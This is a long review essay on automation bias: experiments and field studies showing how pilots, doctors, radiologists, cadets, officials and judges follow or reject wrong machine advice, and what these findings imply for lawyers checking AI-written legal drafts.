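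Mosier also describes a 2007 study in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information that was sometimes contradictory. The pilots noticed the contradictions and responded by working more slowly and thoroughly. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Professional pilots can evidently resolve a conflict between instruments, but they need time to do it.

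The crash of an Airbus A320 into mountains near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how convincing a wrong display can be. Investigators believed that the pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode where the same setting meant descending at 3,300 feet a minute. Mosier points out that the cockpit looks very similar in both modes. The pilots seem to have chosen the wrong mode themselves, so this was not strictly a commission error, but it supports Bainbridge's worry about people who can only judge whether a result looks acceptable.

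### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether automation with constant reliability makes people less watchful. They ran two experiments with a total of 40 participants, over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered with a joystick and managed fuel while automation watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

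The automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at catching the automation's failures. On average, they detected about 33% of failures, compared with about 82% for participants with changing reliability.

The automation's consistency seems to have contributed to these misses. High reliability can't fully explain them, because the constant condition included automation that caught little more than half of the malfunctions. People may stay aware that a machine can fail when its performance varies, but stop watching it closely when its performance is constant, even if it is mediocre.

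The researchers then removed the steering and fuel tasks. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. This result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's theory more closely than Bainbridge's point about the limits of vigilance, because the same monitoring job was difficult only when other work competed with it. On Bainbridge's account, one would expect poor detection even without other tasks, since watching a mostly silent system is dull. The result does not refute her, however, because malfunctions were frequent enough to keep participants occupied, whereas her operators might wait months for one.

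### An aid that proposes a whole plan

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied more complicated advice than a fire message, which is either true or false. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to change an aircraft's route in response to problems such as storms. A good route has to balance safety, fuel, arrival time and passenger comfort, and there may be many reasonable answers.

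The researchers assigned ten pilots to each of three designs. In the first, the pilot sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, timing and best altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The third had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. Every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud.

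The first case involved a line of thunderstorms between Portland and Northbrook, and the pilots' comments show how the designs affected their thinking. One pilot with only the sketching tool drew one route north of the storm and another south of it. While drawing the southern route, he reasoned that the storm might move further south than forecast and left room for that. A pilot with the second design looked at the weather, decided to go north and asked the computer for a route. He said the result looked about like what he had in mind, checked it for turbulence and rain, compared it with the original route and accepted it. His answer was sensible, but he reached it without exploring a southern route.

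The third case tested this difference. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed a poor route. The pilots knew enough to reject this plan, because they understood that storms don't always follow the forecast. The automatic proposal still drew some of them towards the poor route, although they had the same weather displays and sketching tools as the others. With ten pilots in each group, one pilot's choice changes a group's result by ten percentage points, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how strongly the proposal influenced them.

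Pilots had to work out what was missing from the computer's analysis and then think of an alternative. Looking at the right screen was not enough, because the weather maps did not flatly contradict the computer's route the way the gauges contradicted Skitka's aid. Layton and colleagues concluded that the design of the aid strongly affected both how pilots explored the problem and what they chose. Of the early experiments, this is probably the closest to the situation of a lawyer who receives a complete draft.

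### When automation does more of the task

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines 18 experiments to examine how people perform as they hand over more of a task to a machine. It divides the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

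More automation generally improved performance when it worked properly, and it tended to reduce workload, though less consistently. When the automation failed, performance was worse at higher degrees of automation. People also had poorer situation awareness, meaning they understood less of what was going on. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For example, if a system highlights a pressure drop, the operator still has to decide what to do, but if it recommends closing a valve, she only has to approve the recommendation.

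This pattern supports Bainbridge's argument. If design features that help on ordinary days also weaken people's response to a failure, designers face a trade-off that better screens may not remove. Whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile then depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are.

The meta-analysis is less informative about the size of these effects. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, it summarised their results by direction and statistical significance, and so doesn't give an error rate that could be applied to a new system. The boundary between analysis and choice may also be less clear outside the laboratory, since a machine that selects which facts to display has already influenced the decision.

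### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Skitka tried to find out directly why people make commission errors. In the flight task, students might have obeyed the aid without checking the gauges, or they might have checked the gauges and still trusted the computer over them. She reasoned that if people discount other information because it conflicts with a computer's output, they should do so even when both sources are in plain view.

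She gave 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying a two-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices. The scenario varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, which ranged from 50% upwards.

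The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, students leaned slightly towards the computer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came mainly from failing to check, since people used the information sensibly once they had it.

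The scores formed two clusters, one on each side of zero, so some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. More closed-minded students tended to favour the computer, but the correlation was weak.

The scenario is also much easier than flying. It presented the conflict explicitly, stated both reliabilities as percentages and gave students time to compare them. A pilot has to notice the conflict first, and cockpit gauges don't display their reliability. Skitka's result shows that people don't automatically prefer computers, but it can't rule out discounting in a busy or ambiguous situation.

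Later work on simulated process control suggests that people can make commission errors in several ways. Some check only part of the information they need. Others see that the information contradicts the automated advice but dismiss the conflict, and others look at the relevant display without registering what it shows. A computer log can identify the first group, but it would record the other two as having checked.

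### Small samples, planted failures and student volunteers

Many of these experiments are small, and dividing participants into groups makes the samples smaller still. Layton's team partly addressed this by repeating their experiment with a second profession. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion paper with almost the same title, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, which would still leave only about nine people for each design.

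Skitka found the same basic pattern on the student task in another experiment, which also tested training and two-person crews and involved 144 students in 96 crews. They made an average of 3.25 commission errors out of six and 1.85 omission errors. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment but still substantial, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect, although its size varies.

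Another difficulty is that researchers have to plant enough failures to measure anything. Skitka's aid went wrong on 12 events out of 100, which would be intolerable in an airliner. With so many failures, participants may learn that the aid is fallible, so the experiment may underestimate the errors people would make with a machine that almost never fails. Mosier's false fire was more realistic in this respect because it took the pilots by surprise. But a single surprise can only show what share of pilots made the error on that occasion, not how often any one pilot would make it.

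Both approaches have another weakness. People in a simulator know that nobody will die, which probably makes them less careful than they would be at work. They may also suspect that the researchers have arranged for something to go wrong, which probably makes them more careful. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Critics can also object to the use of students, who took part for course credit and had only brief training. Parasuraman and Manzey reply that experts make these errors too. The pilots' response to the false fire supports them, as does Layton's experiment, in which flying experience had no apparent relationship to performance. But none of these studies compared the error rates of novices and experts on the same task, so the evidence shows only that experience does not always prevent these errors. Expertise may well reduce some of them, particularly among people who feel personally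 responsible, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability checked the automation more often.

### Is it rational to follow a reliable aid?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the more fundamental objection that a missed failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. A person with several displays to watch should look most often at those that change quickly or matter most, and only occasionally at one that almost always reads normal. If a failure comes and goes between two looks, she will miss it, even though her strategy was the best one available.

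To demonstrate complacency, researchers must compare how often people look with how often an ideal observer would. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted detected failures, which doesn't show how often participants looked. Their participants' excellent performance with a single task fits Moray and Inagaki's argument as well as it fits the attention theory, because someone with nothing else to do loses nothing by watching constantly. The participants with constantly mediocre automation are harder to defend against the charge of complacency, because an ideal observer would have watched a system that missed nearly half of all malfunctions quite closely.

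Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried to meet the objection by recording what people looked at. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would need to see to confirm each diagnosis, and participants typically left some of them unchecked. This is better evidence than a count of missed failures. But complete verification may not be the right standard, since an ideal observer with limited time could sensibly skip some readings when the aid is nearly always right.

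If ignoring the gauges was a sensible way to save effort, the students in Skitka's experiment should have gained something from it, but it is hard to identify what. They didn't steer significantly better than students without the aid, which would have been the most obvious gain, and they found the task just as difficult. They did respond correctly to more ordinary events, but the aid's prompts could have produced that benefit even if the students had glanced at the gauges before pressing a button.

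The engine fire is a less clear case, but the pilots could still have consulted the other indicators before shutting down the engine. A quick check would have caused only a short delay and could have prevented an unnecessary shutdown. A pilot might argue that fire warnings in real aircraft are usually genuine, and that ignoring a genuine fire is far worse than shutting down a healthy engine on an aircraft that can fly without it. On those assumptions, obeying the warning is better than ignoring it, but the pilots themselves rejected this argument in the questionnaire they filled in afterwards.

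The case for rational reliance generally seems stronger for omission errors than for commission errors. Someone who misses a failure the aid did not flag had no particular reason to look at that instrument at that moment. But a wrong recommendation arrives just when the person is about to act, and she knows exactly which claim to check. If checking is easy and the action is hard to reverse, the aid's reliability is a weak reason to skip the check.

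### Commission errors and the missing human adviser

The simulator experiments show that a false recommendation can cause people to act wrongly even when correct information is available. In Skitka's flight task, the totals imply that unaided students almost never responded to an event that had not happened, so the false directions must have caused the aided students to respond. The comparison between electronic and paper checklists suggests the same effect in professional crews.

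It is less clear that the false warning had to come from a machine, because none of these experiments had a human colleague give the same warning. A co-pilot who announced an engine fire might have persuaded just as many pilots to shut the engine down, in which case "automation bias" would partly be ordinary reliance on advice. The omission results are more specific to automation, because students missed far more of the same events when they had an automated aid to watch for them, though a human lookout might have had a similar effect.

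Skitka recognised that students might have followed the aid in the flight task because they preferred action to inaction. The aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. In her engine scenario, both sources called for a shutdown, and the general preference for the computer disappeared. But the scenario also removed the time pressure and the need to search for information, so it's unclear which change was responsible.

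The 65% figure comes from students who were steering with one hand while using an aid that was right about 94% of the time when it gave a direction. The gauge that contradicted the aid was a few inches away. Because the figure reflects these conditions, it is not a general rate at which people follow wrong advice from machines.

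## Experiments with doctors, soldiers, officials and judges advised by machines

None of the simulator studies compared novices and experts on the same task or had a human colleague give the same wrong advice as the machine. Later experiments in medicine, government and the military partly fill these gaps. They suggest that expertise often reduces commission errors but does not reliably prevent them, and that people may follow a human adviser about as readily as a machine.

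In nearly all of these experiments, the machine gave a single recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. The main exception is a trial in Pakistan in which physicians could consult advice written by a language model.

### How often wrong advice misleads doctors

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, screened almost 14,000 papers for evidence on automation bias and found 74 that met her criteria. Most of these studies found that decision aids improved people's performance overall, as Skitka found with students.

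Only four of the healthcare studies were good enough and similar enough to combine. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's incorrect interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in medication orders that were computer-generated or handwritten. Participants were wrong in 231 of 427 decisions with the computer (54%) and 172 of 407 without it (42%), a difference of about 12 errors per 100 decisions. After weighting the studies, Goddard calculated that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

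Other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In four of these, clinicians replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of all cases. In the study with the 6% rate, they also corrected a wrong answer in 12% of cases, so consulting the system helped on balance.

Some of the studies in the review found no automation bias. In one, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images produced false alarms, but mostly in places that a human reader would not have found suspicious, so readers could easily dismiss them. Machine errors are presumably more dangerous when they resemble conclusions a competent person might reach.

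Goddard then ran her own experiment with 26 British general practitioners. In each of 20 prescribing scenarios, they chose a drug, saw the computer's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was correct 70% of the time. Across all 520 decisions, accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. But in 27 of the 156 decisions where the advice was wrong (17.3%), the doctors abandoned a correct prescription.

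That percentage understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because a doctor whose first answer was wrong had no correct answer to give up. If the doctors' first answers were right about half the time in these cases, as they were overall, the doctors gave up roughly a third of the correct answers that the computer contradicted.

The doctors also seem to have been poor at telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes they made from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, 71.6% were improvements. That is very close to what one would expect if they had accepted advice at random from a system that was right 70% of the time. The sample was small, and few of the doctors Goddard invited took part, so the result may not apply to general practitioners as a whole.

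### Does experience protect?

Some of the most direct comparisons between novices and experts come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

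In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. They read each scan once with AI and once without. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers in both studies gave the correct rating.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
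|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but much more in the brain scan study. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the ratings wrong, while false findings had no measurable effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans.

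Dratsch and colleagues did not compare their results with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Harder images might therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain all of the 60-percentage-point drop among inexperienced readers. The brain scan study did make this comparison, but each row of the table represents only about three readers, so one unusually independent expert could have changed the result for the whole group.

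Experts might make fewer commission errors because they recognise wrong advice, or because they follow less advice of any kind. In the second case, they would also reject correct advice, reducing automation bias but increasing under-reliance.

The general practitioners' results point towards the second explanation. Doctors with more years of practice changed their prescriptions much less often (a correlation of −0.61), but their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their less experienced colleagues'. The mammogram results fit the first explanation better. Very experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the others when the suggestion was right and much more accurate when it was wrong, so any independence they had does not seem to have reduced their accuracy.

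Several other studies found that experts take little advice from AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment, and relied on the AI more when it was right. In the 2026 study, a pilot with mostly nurses, clinicians accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less on average. Expertise might explain the difference, but so might the task, since the dermatologists classified images and the pilot's participants assessed short written cases.

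In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, trained image readers indicated in only two instances that the AI's feedback would change their minds. Such stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behaviour. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

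Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies contradict each other on whether domain experts show automation bias, even when the AI plays a similar role. They attribute many of the contradictions in this field to poorly described tasks, artificial settings and too little testing with intended users. They argue that experts can often decide directly from the raw data, and so depend less on the system's explanation of a particular recommendation. If so, automation bias should be weaker when experts do realistic versions of their own work than when volunteers do an unfamiliar task.

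This kind of protection depends on already knowing roughly what the answer should be. An experienced radiologist has learned this from thousands of mammograms, but a lawyer often researches a point because she doesn't know the answer, so years of practice may protect her less.

### Errors after looking, and errors after a silent aid

Some medical studies also bear on whether people fail to check a computer's advice or check it and then discount what they find. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that some participants made errors even after opening information that showed the computer's advice was wrong.

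An eye-tracking study of mammogram readers supports the attention theory for omission errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. They were also less likely to look directly at these cancers, and looked for less time when they did.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

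If wrong predictions mislead clinicians, the system could withhold those it rates as likely to be harmful. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.

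Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. In the other six, an AI model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. Some clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few correct ones. The researchers could withhold every wrong score because they already knew the diagnoses, which a real system would not.

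The table covers only the decisions for which the system had identified a potentially harmful prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given, where none was needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted, where it was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than they did without AI. They may have done so because they took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. All of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this, so understanding the message did not fully prevent undertreatment.

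Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and 12 among those who hadn't. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The clinicians who had used such software were also more likely to be older and to be physicians.

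All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors. Still, wrong predictions worsened the physicians' performance too, even though they routinely treat the condition.

### Physicians who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to legal drafting. It recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), conventional medical sources, both or neither.

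The 22 physicians in the control group received the model's original recommendations, which contained no errors. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians graded each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

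Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases for which both groups received sound advice. If the whole effect came from the three flawed cases, the difference on those cases would be about twice as large, or 28 points.

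NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The physicians had other sources, knew that language models make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice, yet the planted errors still affected their work. The trial did not include a group without the 20-hour course, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

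The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. Advice that is sound in three cases and wrong in three could still be better than none if the cases are hard enough. The researchers chose the errors themselves, so it matters less that GPT-4o is an old model. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but physicians might also check their advice less.

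Many people suspect that fluent prose is more persuasive than a score or a label. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong diagnosis, one as a bare label and the other with a page of generated reasoning. Qazi's trial used only the written recommendations.

### Cadets, the public and a human adviser

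*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether professional training makes a difference by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All the members of the public were 25 or younger and had attended university, so they were similar to the cadets in age and education.

Participants judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials they then saw a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues concentrated on the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to confirm the answer themselves.

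When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, experience with it and skill in the practice rounds. The unadjusted figures are 3.9% and 9.0%, but they appear to also include trials in which the AI was right.

The gap is large, but its cause is less clear. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, which may have made them more careful. They also got 77% of practice identifications right, compared with 52% for the public, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove this advantage. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were still students, so the study provides little evidence about experienced officers.

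Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. The figure is hard to take at face value because it seems to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice. Only about half of those trials had correct advice, so 45% of the total would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, and if so, it is a very poor measure of aversion.

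Unlike the simulator experiments, the study included a human adviser for comparison. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst. Members of the public changed theirs in 12.1% and 11.1% of trials, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Wrong advice caused errors, but there is little sign that it caused more of them when it came from a machine.

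The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Such trust would be sensible outside the experiment, but within it the description carried no information, because both kinds of adviser gave right and wrong recommendations. A vendor's assurance that it has tested a product thoroughly could have a similar effect on a careful professional.

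### Officials and biased recommendations

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc similarly found that participants did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert in any of three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from one or the other, together with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

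Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether advice carried more authority when it came from a machine than from a human, and it did not. This finding is narrower than "no automation bias" might suggest, because someone who follows an algorithm's wrong advice still makes a commission error, even if she would have followed a human too.

In the second experiment, they did find another problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. A reviewer who did this would seem independent because she rejected some recommendations, but stereotypes would lead her to reject the wrong ones.

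The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the participants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, a vivid example of harm can change how professionals treat advice, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Alternatively, civil servants may behave differently from the general public.

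The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of biased AI systems with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory one from influencing decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

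A hiring recommendation is harder to verify than the shape of an aircraft's tail. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so an overseer who sees one candidate at a time may be unable to detect it. The professionals may therefore have failed despite taking care. This supports the Commission's position in its draft guidelines that adding a human reviewer does not exempt a high-risk system.

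A reviewer's attitudes and workload can also matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, gave 2,784 participants an annotation task with AI-generated suggestions. People accepted more incorrect suggestions when they had to supply the correction themselves, and those with favourable views of AI caught fewer errors than sceptics. Most participants had no professional reputation at stake, but the first finding probably applies to professionals too, because correcting a paragraph of a draft may take hours longer than striking it out.

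### Do real consequences make people more careful?

None of the experiments described so far put a participant's patients or career at risk. Records of real decisions avoid this problem, though they usually lack a comparison group.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. The doctors had strong professional reasons to check the diagnosis and were trained to read the tracings themselves. Some might have misread them without the computer, so the study cannot show how many of the errors the computer caused.

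Military operators have also shown poor judgment when lives were at stake. During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and its operators shot both down, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

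Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly as wrongly accepting it. Kahn and colleagues point out that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Two incidents can't establish how often either error happens, but they suggest that high stakes may bring time pressure and fear as well as extra care. It isn't obvious which will have the stronger effect.

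### Judges and risk scores

In many US courts, software or a points-based formula estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear for trial, and the judge considers this score when deciding on release or sentence. These judges have real responsibility, legal training and the power to reject the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds no sign that judges over-rely on the scores.

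The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. In some, judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, with a recommendation about release. They followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, but receiving the score and recommendation did not significantly change how often they released people who went on to reoffend or were too strict with people who would not have. The result was the same across gender and race.

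A 70% agreement rate does not show that judges deferred to the score, because they would probably have reached many of the same decisions without it. The score seems to have changed their decisions little. Laboratory studies with members of the public also suggest that algorithmic advice has a small effect. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

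Observational studies offer somewhat more support for the idea that risk scores have an effect. A review of 22 of them found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk assessment. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt risk scores often change other practices at the same time.

Judges frequently override the recommendations. In Virginia, an algorithm advised sentencing judges on which offenders could safely avoid prison. Its influence fell over time, whereas growing complacency among judges would have increased it. The judges were more likely to depart from the advice towards leniency for some groups, depending on age, marital status and employment, and they departed from it towards longer sentences for Black defendants. The last pattern may reflect racial bias, in which case overriding the algorithm made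 some decisions worse.

In another study, of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case file. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. As with the general practitioners, disagreeing with the machine helped only when the person had a good reason.

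Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence should ease fears of automation bias among judges. This seems reasonable for risk scores, but researchers did not plant wrong scores in any of the field studies to see whether judges would catch them. It is also usually impossible to say that a score was wrong in an individual case, because a defendant with a 20% risk of reoffending may reoffend without the estimate being mistaken. The studies therefore measure how much judges rely on scores in general and cannot show how often they follow wrong ones (commission errors).

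The tools are also not especially accurate. One review of pretrial instruments found that they rated a person who went on to misbehave as riskier than one who didn't 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges have good reason to discount such advice, and they can form their own view of the defendant from the hearing and the file. Their resistance to a mediocre score is weak evidence of how they would treat a well-written draft judgment that is right about almost everything.

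## How checking a legal draft differs from checking an alarm

A pilot who doubts a fire warning can check it against another instrument in seconds, but a lawyer who doubts a sentence in an AI-written memo has to find the judgment it cites, read the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. She may then have to do the same for 19 other sentences. Most of the simulator experiments used tasks closer to the pilot's. Several of these differences should make commission errors more common in legal review, although having more time should make them rarer.

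### Many claims instead of one signal

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of people who made errors while using automation. They rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to establish whether the automation is right. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, whereas researchers in aviation and process control had mostly believed it appeared only when people had several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem and were complex to verify, a description that fits reviewing a legal memo well.

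This is a good reason to expect more commission errors in legal review, but the evidence is a pattern across very different experiments. Few of the 40 studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with automation than without it.

In a direct test of complexity, by contrast, more material to check did not produce more commission errors. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students worked through scenarios that listed either three drugs or eight, with more patient information in the longer ones. When the system gave a false warning about a safe drug, students wrongly left that drug out in 69% of the short scenarios and 64% of the long ones.

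Longer scenarios did seem to make each check shorter. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analysed the computer logs from the same experiment. Among students who opened the drug reference, the share of time they spent reading it fell from 33.6% in short scenarios to 19.5% in long ones. Given the median completion times, that is roughly 55 seconds for the three drugs in a short scenario and 63 seconds for the eight in a long one, or about 18 and 8 seconds per drug.

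The long scenarios also contained more patient details to compare with each drug, which probably made each check harder. But the reference gave clear and sufficient information to identify the errors, and a judgment may not do that for errors in a legal claim. The experiment therefore only partly tests what happens in legal review.

Fluent prose may also lead lawyers to rely too much on a draft. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that persuasive, human-like text has this effect. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and *Augmentation or erosion* found no direct test in medicine either. A draft's length could help the reviewer, because a lawyer who finds one invented case will probably distrust the rest of the memo, whereas a pilot who hears a single alarm gets no such hint.

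### A source that the reviewer has to find

The researchers had told the medical students to double-check every alert, and the students could open the drug reference with a click. They still opened no reference in about 35% of scenarios. False warnings misled them more often when they had not opened the relevant entry, but 45.9% of those who had opened it still followed the false warning.

Both results suggest that commission errors will be more common when the source is harder to reach and interpret, as it usually is in law. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases in the US can charge up to $100 for a query. Of the opinions their AI checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. In Canada, a free public database contains nearly all judgments since 2001, and one tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search". The same draft could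 be much cheaper to check in one country than in another.

The source also has to be independent of the tool, as the gauges in the simulator were. If a lawyer relies on the tool's own summary of a case, that summary may repeat the mistake in the draft.

### More time, but not always a settled answer

Pilots resolved contradictions between instruments better when they had time, so a lawyer with an afternoon to review a memo should make fewer commission errors than a pilot with a few seconds. This advantage shrinks as the draft gets longer. At 12 minutes per claim, a memo with 20 claims takes four hours to check. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some students while they were reading the drug reference and found no significant effect on their errors.

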